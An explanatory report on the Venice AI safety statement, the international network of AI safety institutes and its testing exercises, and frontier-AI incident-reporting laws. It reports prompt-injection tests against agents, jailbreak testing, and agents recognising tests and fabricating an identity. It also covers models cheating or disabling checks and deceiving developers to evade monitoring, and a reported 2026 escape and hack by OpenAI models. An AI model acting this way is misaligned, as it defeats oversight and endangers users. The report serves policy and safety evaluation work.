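# The Venice Proposals for AI Emergency Preparedness and the Network of AI Safety Institutes

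## What are the Venice statement and the network of AI safety institutes?

The Venice statement is a set of requests to governments about the most serious risks of artificial intelligence. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on it in September 2024 at the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where senior researchers from both sides look for common positions. Its full title is IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). "Public good" is a term from economics for something, such as clean air, that benefits people whether or not they have paid for it.

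The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is an association of government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their dangers. Nine countries and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The Venice statement and the network both concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and both start from the premise that no country can manage the risks alone. The network launched about ten weeks after the Venice meeting, but it was not the governments' reply to the scientists, because ministers had already announced it in May. The two plans do overlap, and judging how much requires checking who asked for what, and when.

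### The scientists' dialogues

Diplomats call talks about an issue between states "Track II" when the participants do not represent those states. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, describes such talks as informal channels for ideas that official negotiators "may be unable or unwilling to discuss in public", and gives the first two IDAIS meetings as examples.

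The usual model for such meetings is Pugwash. In the Noema magazine article *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels recalls that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called in 1955 for scientists from East and West to meet about the danger of nuclear weapons. About thirty of them did so in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and Gardels credits the conferences that followed with influencing several arms control treaties. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, the think tank that hosted the Venice meeting, so he is not a neutral judge of the comparison. Pugwash was also slow, with the first treaty on Gardels's list, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, coming six years after the first conference.

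Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first AI dialogue in October 2023. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum organises the meetings. It began as a project of FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS.

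That first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley and a partner in the event. The organisers therefore call it IDAIS-Oxford. Gardels places it at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London. The mistake is understandable, because governments held their own AI Safety Summit there shortly afterwards, but the scientists' dialogue was not part of that summit.

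At the second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on a list of red lines, things that no AI system should ever be able or allowed to do. They included copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, deceiving its creators and helping people to build weapons of mass destruction. The Venice dialogue then took up the question of who would enforce these limits. A fourth dialogue followed in Shanghai in 2025 and a fifth, on AI-enabled attacks, in London in 2026, as Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports.

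### Who met in Venice, and for whom they spoke

The organisers' press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), dates the meeting to 6–8 September 2024. IDAIS's website gives 5–8 September, but also describes the meeting as lasting three days. The organisers released the statement on 16 September.

All four founders took part, as did Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who works on AI governance, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined remotely, according to the New York Times report that Portside reprinted as *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against ‘Catastrophic Risks’*. Hadfield illustrated the problem they had come to discuss by asking the newspaper "who are you going to call?" if, in six months, someone detects models that are starting to improve themselves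 autonomously.

IDAIS lists 33 signatories to the Venice statement, and not all of them are scientists. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Fu Ying is a former Chinese diplomat. Tang Jie is chief scientist of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Sam Bowman works at its American competitor Anthropic. Four signatories work for the Safe AI Forum itself. Several of the Chinese signatories came from state-funded research institutions that advise the government.

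IDAIS lists Kwok-Yan Lam as executive director of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, and Ong Chen Hui as an assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singaporean regulator. It lists nobody as an official of the American or Chinese government. The think tank IAPS uses the term "track 1.5" for unofficial talks that include some government officials. By that definition, Venice was arguably closer to track 1.5 than to pure Track II, at least for Singapore.

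The statement has no legal force and does not commit the signatories' employers or countries to anything. Any influence it has comes from the signatories' reputations and their access to people in power. The organisers planned for this by setting aside the first half of the meeting for drafting, then bringing in policymakers to whom the scientists could present the result. Bengio, one of the founders, also had an official role by then, as the British government had commissioned him in 2023 to chair the writing of an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI.

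### What the scientists asked for

The statement contains three proposals:

- Governments should conclude emergency preparedness agreements under an international body, through which national authorities would register powerful models, report incidents, draw up contingency plans and agree on tripwires, meaning danger signs fixed in advance that set off a response.
- Developers should have to satisfy their national authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines, and for the most capable models they should do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.
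- Governments and philanthropists should pay for independent research around the world into AI safety and into verification, which means ways to check what a developer or a state claims about its AI without having to trust it.

The signatories of the Venice statement wanted an international body in addition to national AI safety institutes, although the proposals alone may suggest that they wanted it as a replacement. In the opening of the official text, they call governments' efforts to set up these institutes "laudable" and write that states "must sufficiently resource AI Safety Institutes". But they think states have to go further. Each state should first develop authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders, and these authorities should then work out a global contingency plan together. The signatories also want an international regime to prevent the development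 of models that could cause a global catastrophe, but only "in the longer term".

The scientists wanted both national institutions and an international body that builds on them. The international body, described in the first proposal, would bring the national authorities together and ensure that every state adopts a minimum set of precautions.

Part of the confusion may come from Noema, where Gardels presents the three recommendations as "reported here in full" but leaves out the passage on the institutes. His version of the recommendations also differs in places from the official text. In the official text, research funds would grow to "a significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research and development, where Noema has "a third". In their statement from Ditchley Park, the scientists similarly asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.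 Noema may have worked from an earlier draft. Governments' actions should be judged against the official text.

### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI, does research on it and writes guidance. Britain founded the first one. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced it on 26 October 2023. It opened on 2 November, the last day of the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the Frontier AI Taskforce had already spent four months building a team that could evaluate frontier models, and the institute took over the team and its chair, Ian Hogarth.

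The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), explains why the institute should be part of the state. Most testing of advanced models took place within the companies that made them, and outsiders had no way to verify the results. Some tests also bear on national security and require secret knowledge that only governments hold. The institute would therefore test models itself, checking, for instance, whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, deceive their operators, or replicate without human help. It would also do basic research and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

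The same paper sets firm limits. The institute "is not a regulator". It would not declare any system safe, it would bear no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and the information channels would be voluntary. (The British government has since renamed it the AI Security Institute and placed it in the Cabinet Office.)

The United States announced its own institute at the same summit. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* places it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards but is not a regulator. Japan and Singapore followed within months, and the European Union set up an AI office with a safety unit, as the Atlantic Council noted in 2024.

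The signatories of the Venice statement write of AI safety "institutes" when they praise what governments have already done, but of "authorities" when they propose what should come next. These authorities would put model registration into practice, and developers would have to demonstrate to them that their systems will not cross the red lines. The British institute of 2023 could not have required registration or such demonstrations without new powers. The signatories do not say whether the existing institutes should grow into these authorities or whether states should create them separately.

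### The order of events

The scientists and the governments were working at the same time, and the sequence is easiest to see side by side.

| Date | Scientists | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | First dialogue, Ditchley Park; statement published on 31 October | Britain announces its institute on 26 October |
| 1–2 November 2023 | – | Bletchley summit; Britain launches its institute and the United States announces one |
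| 10–11 March 2024 | Second dialogue, Beijing | – |
| 21 May 2024 | – | Seoul Statement of Intent |
| 6–8 September 2024 | Third dialogue, Venice; statement published on 16 September | – |
| 20–21 November 2024 | – | Launch of the network in San Francisco |

China took part in the governments' first agreement but not in the later steps toward the network. On the first day at Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a general declaration with the European Union, according to a press release by the UK government (2023). On the second day, a smaller group met AI companies to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China. The same eleven parties signed the Seoul statement six months later. The group from which the network grew had therefore formed by November 2023, ten months before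 the Venice meeting.

Accounts differ on when the network began. The Atlantic Council wrote that the Seoul statement "establishes" it, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Inaugural Convening of International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco* refers to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's "announcement of the launch" at Seoul. But in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the signatory governments declare only a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners".

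The network launched in San Francisco, with the United States as its first chair. Kenya had joined by then, but Germany and Italy, which had both signed at Seoul, were not listed as members. TIME called China's absence "notable". In their mission statement, the members describe themselves as "affirming and building on" the Seoul statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

The governments at Seoul cannot have taken the idea of a network from Venice, because the Venice meeting took place more than three months later. If anything, the governments influenced the scientists, who held a session on AI safety institutes in Venice and then endorsed them. But the scientists had already written in the Ditchley Park statement that "we need a global network of dedicated AI safety research and governance institutions". They published it almost seven months before Seoul and two days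 before the first institute opened, although Sunak had already announced that institute. This timing does not show that the statement influenced any government, and the idea may already have been circulating by late October 2023. Any influence from Venice itself would have to appear in what the network's members wrote or did after September 2024, beginning with the mission statement from San Francisco.

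## What is the network allowed to do, and what has it done?

The network has no powers of its own. Its members can do together whatever they agree on and their national laws allow, and none of them has to take part. Two short texts describe its purpose: the Seoul Statement of Intent of May 2024 and the mission statement adopted at the San Francisco launch that November. The members have run three joint testing exercises, and in 2026 they published their first common guidance on testing AI models.

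### The founding texts

In the Seoul statement, as the UK government published it, the signatories express a "shared intent to take steps toward fostering common international scientific understanding" of AI safety. They list seven steps that this "may include", among them building up each other's capacity for research and testing, exchanging test methods and data, and setting up shared technical resources. Some steps are qualified further. For instance, the signatories would share information about models' capabilities and risks only "as appropriate". The list also includes "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents", the closest the text comes to the incident reporting that the Venice signatories asked for later that year.

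This left the network's agenda almost entirely open. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CSIS shortly before the launch, pointed out that the Seoul signatories had defined no specific goals or mechanisms. The paper urged the members to decide what they wanted to achieve, by when, and how their group would differ from the many other international bodies already working on AI.

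The members settled part of the network's role in San Francisco. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes their institutes as "technical organisations". The network is to be "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world", according to the passages quoted in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. The members chose four areas of work: research on AI safety, best practices for testing, guidance (common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results), and inclusion (sharing information and involving countries at every stage of development). They again use the language of intention, saying that they "aim to facilitate" a common technical understanding of risks and "intend to encourage" a general approach to safety.

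Neither text is a treaty, and neither penalizes a member that does nothing. The governments also gave the network no authority over companies, so it cannot demand a model for testing, ask a developer for records or delay a release. A member that wants access to an unreleased model must rely on its own law or on an agreement with the developer. CSIS quotes Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the American institute, as saying it had "commitments from all of the leading frontier model developers" to cooperate on tests, but the companies had made these commitments to her institute and not to the other nine members. The governments had not obliged her institute to share the results with them.

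The founding texts provide no common budget. The $11 million that the organisers announced at the launch consisted of separate pledges by three governments and three private funders to support research on synthetic content such as deepfakes. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia promised about $1.4 million a year for its own national science agency. The Knight Foundation added $3 million. The American development agency USAID set aside $3.8 million for safe and responsible AI in its partner countries, and research on synthetic content was only one of the permitted uses.

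The network also had a chair when it began, but no settled rules for how it would run. According to NIST, the members still had to discuss governance, structure and how often to meet at the launch. There they issued a joint statement on risk assessment that set out principles and left the procedure for later.

### The members

The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list was the same in July 2026 as at the launch.

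CSIS counted Germany and Italy as potential members after Seoul, but in September 2024 Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that Kenya would take the last seat. Germany and Italy are therefore represented only through the European Union, whose AI Office takes part in the network's work. France is represented through the EU and also has its own seat. China is not a member.

Not every member had an AI safety institute when it joined, so the mission statement refers to "government mandated offices" alongside institutes. CSIS described institutes, or plans for them, in every member country except France, Kenya and Australia, and took the inclusion of those three as a sign that more institutes would follow.

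### Three joint testing exercises

In a joint testing exercise, several institutes test the same AI systems to compare and improve their methods. The members have published results from three of these exercises.

| Results published | Lead institutes | Systems tested | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks |
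| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | About 700 prompts, in ten languages; two cybersecurity benchmarks |
| July 2025 | Singapore (data leakage and fraud), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Two anonymised models in each part | 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages; two cybersecurity benchmarks |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot in which the three lead institutes gave Meta's Llama model two benchmarks, one in school mathematics and one in reading comprehension. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The members acknowledged that both benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they wanted to find out whether three government laboratories would get the same score from the same model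 on the same test.

The three teams' first results differed. In mathematics, Singapore measured 89.9% correct answers, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and logs, and traced the gap to how their software extracted the answer from the model's output and to the limits they had set on the output's length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

In reading comprehension, the scores differed even though there was no error to correct. The American team had spent extra time writing instructions that suited the test, and got a score of 82.7. Singapore and Britain used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. Each approach was defensible. But if governments had agreed to raise an alarm whenever a model scored 80 or higher on some dangerous skill, gaps of this size would have led the United States to raise it, but not Singapore or Britain. Any international agreement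 that relies on thresholds, as the Venice proposals do, therefore needs common methods of measurement first.

The American institute also tested the model's general knowledge in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages with little training material, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The members examined this gap in their next exercise.

Most developers test their safeguards mainly in English, and a refusal that works in English may fail in Telugu. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes how the network's members checked this. They produced more than 6,000 translations of English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the prompts through both models. A third model marked each response as acceptable or not,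 and speakers of each language checked its judgments.

Human evaluators judged an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which model got which score. Scores in other languages were mostly a little lower than in English, and always within about 10 to 15% of it. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, with only about half of the responses acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some of the other languages.

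The finding about the judge probably matters more for future testing, because laboratories increasingly use one model to grade another, since human reviewers are slow and expensive. Here the judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones. It most often wrongly passed responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help. In one case, the user asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The response explained what the test required and recommended legal advice. The judge passed it because of the warnings, but the human reviewer thought the detail and tone encouraged the user to go ahead.

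These figures are only indicative because the members reported a single run for each language, and in most languages few people checked the responses. Translation also caused problems. The Canadian team reviewed the Cantonese responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada and found that some requests were no longer improper there. One concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

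In a separate cybersecurity part of the exercise, the members tested Mistral Large with more than 130,000 prompts and 40 agentic tasks, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). They used a public benchmark and one that France had developed. Having learned from the pilot, they agreed on their instructions to the model in advance, which shortened the review afterwards. They warned readers not to treat any of the results as a sign that a model was safe to release.

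By 2025 companies were deploying agents, systems that plan actions and carry them out with tools such as email or a web browser. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) records that the members published their exercise on agents to accompany a July meeting in Vancouver. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls the exercise the largest to date.

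*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the part on data leakage and fraud in detail. The agents faced three kinds of task. In some, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to a stranger. In the rest, the request was innocent but easy to handle badly, such as posting a set of tweets when one of them contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so no real money or data could be lost or leaked.

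The agents passed far less often than the chat models had. One passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to make safe, but warn that the models and tasks differed from those of the earlier exercise. The low pass rates also partly reflect a lack of skill. An agent could fail an innocent task by refusing to help or by being unable to operate its tools, and in English about 30% of the innocent tasks went wrong in execution. An agent that lacks the skill to commit fraud today may also become more dangerous as it improves.

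Two judge models disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, even more often than the judge in the language exercise. They were usually too lenient. Some agents also appeared to notice that they were being tested. One invented an identity and used it to apply for an American Social Security number, while describing the task as an exercise in simulating a real application. Such tests may not show how an agent would behave if it believed the situation was real.

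In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office changed one setting at a time to see how each affected the results. Doubling the limit on the text an agent could process per attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), brought almost no extra successes. UK AISI cautioned that more capable models might make better use of the higher limit. The teams also found that the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated the agents' abilities.

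UK AISI and Seah and colleagues do not list the American institute among the participants in this exercise, although Japan AISI counts ten participating countries. The United States had helped lead the pilot and had contributed analysis to the cybersecurity tests of February 2025. Neither account of the agent exercise explains the American institute's absence, but the exercise took place at an unsettled time for the institute. It still chaired the network in February, when the government left it out of the Paris AI summit. By May, the Trump administration was preparing to rename it, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

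### The name without "safety"

In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a different name from the one Axios had reported. Britain had already changed "Safety" to "Security" in its own institute's name in February (UKTN, 2025). The network dropped "Safety" from its name in December, after a meeting in San Diego alongside the research conference NeurIPS, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as its coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) presented the change as part of a trend, which continued into 2026. In late May 2026 NIST took "Safety" out of the name of its consortium of outside organisations, citing expanded goals that included innovation and adoption (The National, 2026).

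In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government says the network's new name reflects the members' "evolving priorities" and will help the science of testing keep up with the technology. It also argues that reliable tests create public trust, which leads people to adopt AI. It does not explain why the network dropped the word "safety" from its name.

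Carvao (2025) criticised the American institute's change of name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Carvao was not writing about the network, but there is some evidence of the same turn there. In 2024 the members wanted a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations", whereas the aim in the British announcement of 2025 is to measure and evaluate "the capabilities of advanced AI". One can measure what a system can do without asking what harm might follow or how to prevent it.

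The American account of the new network also supports the critics, because the aims it describes are far from treating AI safety as a global public good. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests".

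The members' practical work changed less than the name. They had concentrated on methods of measurement since the pilot, and the new name describes that work more accurately. The United States also stayed in the network, and GMF's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* lists continued membership among the Trump administration's AI policies. A name without "safety" may have made that decision easier, though this is a guess.

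### The guidance of 2026

In February 2026 the members published the points they had agreed on in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight of them. Several concern the test itself. Evaluators should decide beforehand what they want to find out, adjust the test to that purpose, check the quality of the results, and allow for different languages and cultures. They should also estimate how uncertain the results are and consider whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. The remaining points are about reporting. Evaluators should describe each test separately, in enough detail for others to repeat it, and put the main findings in language policymakers can understand.

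Few researchers would object to any of this, but the members could not settle five questions. They did not agree on whether a test should always start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to give up when money is short, or how flexible a standard report should be. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, including the tools and software around a model, but not on how to do it. They also left open what information evaluators should share, because details that let others check a test can also help people misuse a model. The Seoul signatories had left the same question open 21 months earlier by using the words "as appropriate".

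The fuller guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. They wrote it for third-party evaluators, organisations that test AI models made by someone else. It builds on a NIST document, and the American influence on its content is plain, since NIST had said in February that the preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's work.

Under the guidance, an evaluator first defines the ability to be tested, then looks for existing benchmarks that measure it. They should reject those that are too easy or too hard to separate the models, and consider whether a model may have seen the questions during training. The next step is "capability elicitation", which means adjusting instructions and settings until the model performs as well as it can. This step produced the different reading scores in 2024. The members now recommend keeping three separate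 sets of questions: two to five questions for first experiments, roughly 70 to 80% of the total for adjusting the test, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. Adjusting instructions on the same questions used for the final score inflates the result, and the members call this one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

Other recommendations correspond to problems in the joint exercises. Evaluators should keep full logs and record every setting, compare a judge model's verdicts with those of people, and run each question several times, which the members themselves had mostly not done. They should also watch for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online or disabling a check it has failed. The members warn that a model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, even if its output never mentions the test.

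Later research has superseded the 2025 exercise on how larger budgets affect cybersecurity tests. The guidance refers to a newer study by the British institute, whose title reports that bigger budgets "reveal higher success rates".

The members limited the guidance to automated tests, which software or another model grades, and mostly to tests of capability. They left out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. One would need these methods to check most of the red lines that the scientists had agreed on in Beijing. For example, checking whether a model is inclined to deceive its creators requires tests of propensity, and checking whether it can copy itself without permission largely requires tests of agents. The members refer readers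 to other publications on some of these methods and may cover them later.

They also left out how to interpret results, although "interpreting tests of advanced AI systems" was one of the tasks they set themselves in 2024. Two institutes that follow the guidance should now get similar scores from the same model, but they have no common rule for deciding when a score indicates danger.

Individual members have since tried to answer some of the questions left open in February, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about details that would help someone build weapons, mount cyberattacks or break safeguards. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to start with quick tests and ask what result would change a decision. Singapore's institute explains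 how to test a complete system in realistic conditions. The members plan to work next on common practices for testing agents.

This guidance is not binding, but members can impose their own requirements. For example, NAAIMES notes in a footnote that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. CSIS suggested in 2024 that the EU AI Office might draw on the network's work when writing its rules for developers. That would be the most direct way for the network's methods to gain legal force, though the force would come from EU law rather than from the network.

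## Did the network take up the emergency preparedness proposals?

The network did not take up most of the proposals. It brings national institutes together, which was the Venice signatories' first request, and its founders said in Seoul that they might monitor AI incidents. But the main documents its members have published since then are about testing models, and none sets out how governments would report an incident to each other or respond to an emergency. Meanwhile, the European Union, China and several American states have introduced some of the proposed measures at home.

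### The proposal, step by step

IDAIS proposes that governments begin by agreeing on the technical and institutional measures they need for advanced AI systems, "regardless of their development timescale". Experts disagree about how soon dangerous systems will arrive, and an agreement that waited for them to settle the question would probably come too late.

An international body would then bring the national AI safety authorities together to talk to each other and to work jointly on writing and auditing safety regulations. It would also ensure that every state adopts a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires. The signatories do not describe how these would work, but the purpose of each is fairly clear. An authority would use a register to see which powerful models exist and who runs them, and disclosures to learn what the models can do. States might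 agree, as a tripwire, that any model able to copy itself to other computers without help must stay offline until the authority has examined it.

Safety authorities and experts would also set up incident reporting, write contingency plans and keep a list of verified safety practices up to date.

Over time, the body could set standards and verify that states apply the safety assurance framework at home. States could back the standards with incentives and penalties. The statement's only example is market access, which a country might lose for its AI products if it ignored the standards.

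The signatories expect the body to ensure from the start that states adopt the minimum measures, but they propose penalties only for the later stage. Until then, the body would have to rely on persuasion.

The proposals also leave most of the institutional questions open. They do not specify whether the body would rest on a treaty, who would pay for it, how its members would vote, or whether one large state could block a decision. They do not define an incident. The most serious omission is that nobody has the job of declaring an emergency, so it is unclear when a contingency plan would take effect. The forum post *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* treats this as the basic institutional problem: "who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency?"

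Some vagueness is normal in a statement of this kind, and may have made this one easier for Chinese and Western scientists to sign. It also meant that governments never had a concrete plan to accept or reject.

### What the network's texts contain

The table compares each part of the proposal with the Seoul statement, the mission statement of November 2024 and the members' later publications.

| Venice proposal | The network's texts and work | Taken up? |
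|---|---|---|
| A body that brings safety authorities together | A forum for institutes and similar offices, without China | Partly |
| Joint work on writing and auditing regulations | Shared testing methods, which members may use in their own rules | Partly |
| Model registration | Nothing | Absent |
| Disclosure | Sharing of information about models "as appropriate" (Seoul) | Partly |
| Tripwires | Common ways to measure capabilities, but no agreed danger signs or responses | Absent |
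| Incident reporting | Monitoring of incidents as a possible step (Seoul), missing from the four areas of work | Mentioned, then dropped |
| Contingency plans | Nothing | Absent |
| An updated list of verified practices | Guidance on automated testing (2026) | Partly |
| Standards enforced through verification and market access | Voluntary guidance only | Absent |

Even the first row makes the network look somewhat better than it is, because most members sent technical institutes rather than authorities with powers to act. The EU's AI Office is the clearest exception. An emergency plan without China would also leave out one of the two countries where the leading developers work.

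The row on incidents concerns monitoring, which was only a possible step in the UK government's text of the Seoul statement. The government sounded more certain in its announcement that day, writing that the network's work "will include" monitoring such incidents where they occur. Digitalisation World also published the announcement, as *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes*.

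Six months later, the idea was no longer on the agenda. The US Department of Commerce planned the launch meeting around three topics it considered urgent, including synthetic content and foundation model testing. The members then chose four areas of work, and incidents were not among them. They could have included incident reports under information sharing, but their joint exercises, the February 2026 consensus points and the July 2026 guidance all deal with measurement.

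The members left incidents out in November 2024, under the Biden administration and before the Trump administration took office. The Venice statement had been public for two months by then, so on this point the governments moved away from a position the scientists had already stated.

For tripwires, the network's choice is defensible because measurement has to come first, as the differing scores in the pilot exercise showed. This defense is much weaker for incident reporting. Governments could agree on whom to call and what to tell them without any advance in the science of testing.

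### Who must report an incident, and to whom

Several governments have introduced their own reporting duties. The table covers those in the EU, California and New York. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
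| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | As in California |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Urgent cases | 2 days after serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | As in California |

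The European deadlines come from a code of practice. Developers can follow the code or show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A report under the code describes what happened, the harm, the people affected, the model's role and the root cause. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Developers must also look for incidents in the media, in research and in public databases, and give users a way to report them. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to file one.

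In California, developers have to report only "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property.
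- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York uses the same four categories, and its main improvement is speed. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours begin as soon as the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

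Three of the four categories apply only once somebody has suffered harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, see this as a basic flaw in both the American and the European rules. Suppose a criminal group steals the weights of a model that can help people build biological weapons. The developer may notice the theft within hours, but any deaths would come later, far from its systems, and it might never learn of them. In California and New York, the developer would not have to report the theft alone. The EU's code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But Gomez and colleagues read the AI Act's definition of a serious incident as requiring actual harm in nearly all cases, so it is unclear whether a theft that had hurt nobody would count.

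The 24-hour rule does not close this gap, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

California's legislators narrowed SB 53, the state's AI safety law, by limiting some categories to incidents that result in harm and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. As a result, the law did not cover a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety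 plans after rejecting*, 2026).

Very little of this information has to be shared between countries, although a report to the AI Office informs an authority responsible for the whole EU market. California's officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which might allow it to warn London or Seoul. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

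The reports also mostly bypass the network, since the AI Office is the only one of the three recipients that takes part in it. A Californian report could reach CAISI, the American member, if state officials chose to forward it to the federal government and the federal government passed it on. The other members would then learn of it only if CAISI told them.

### Registration, disclosure and tripwires

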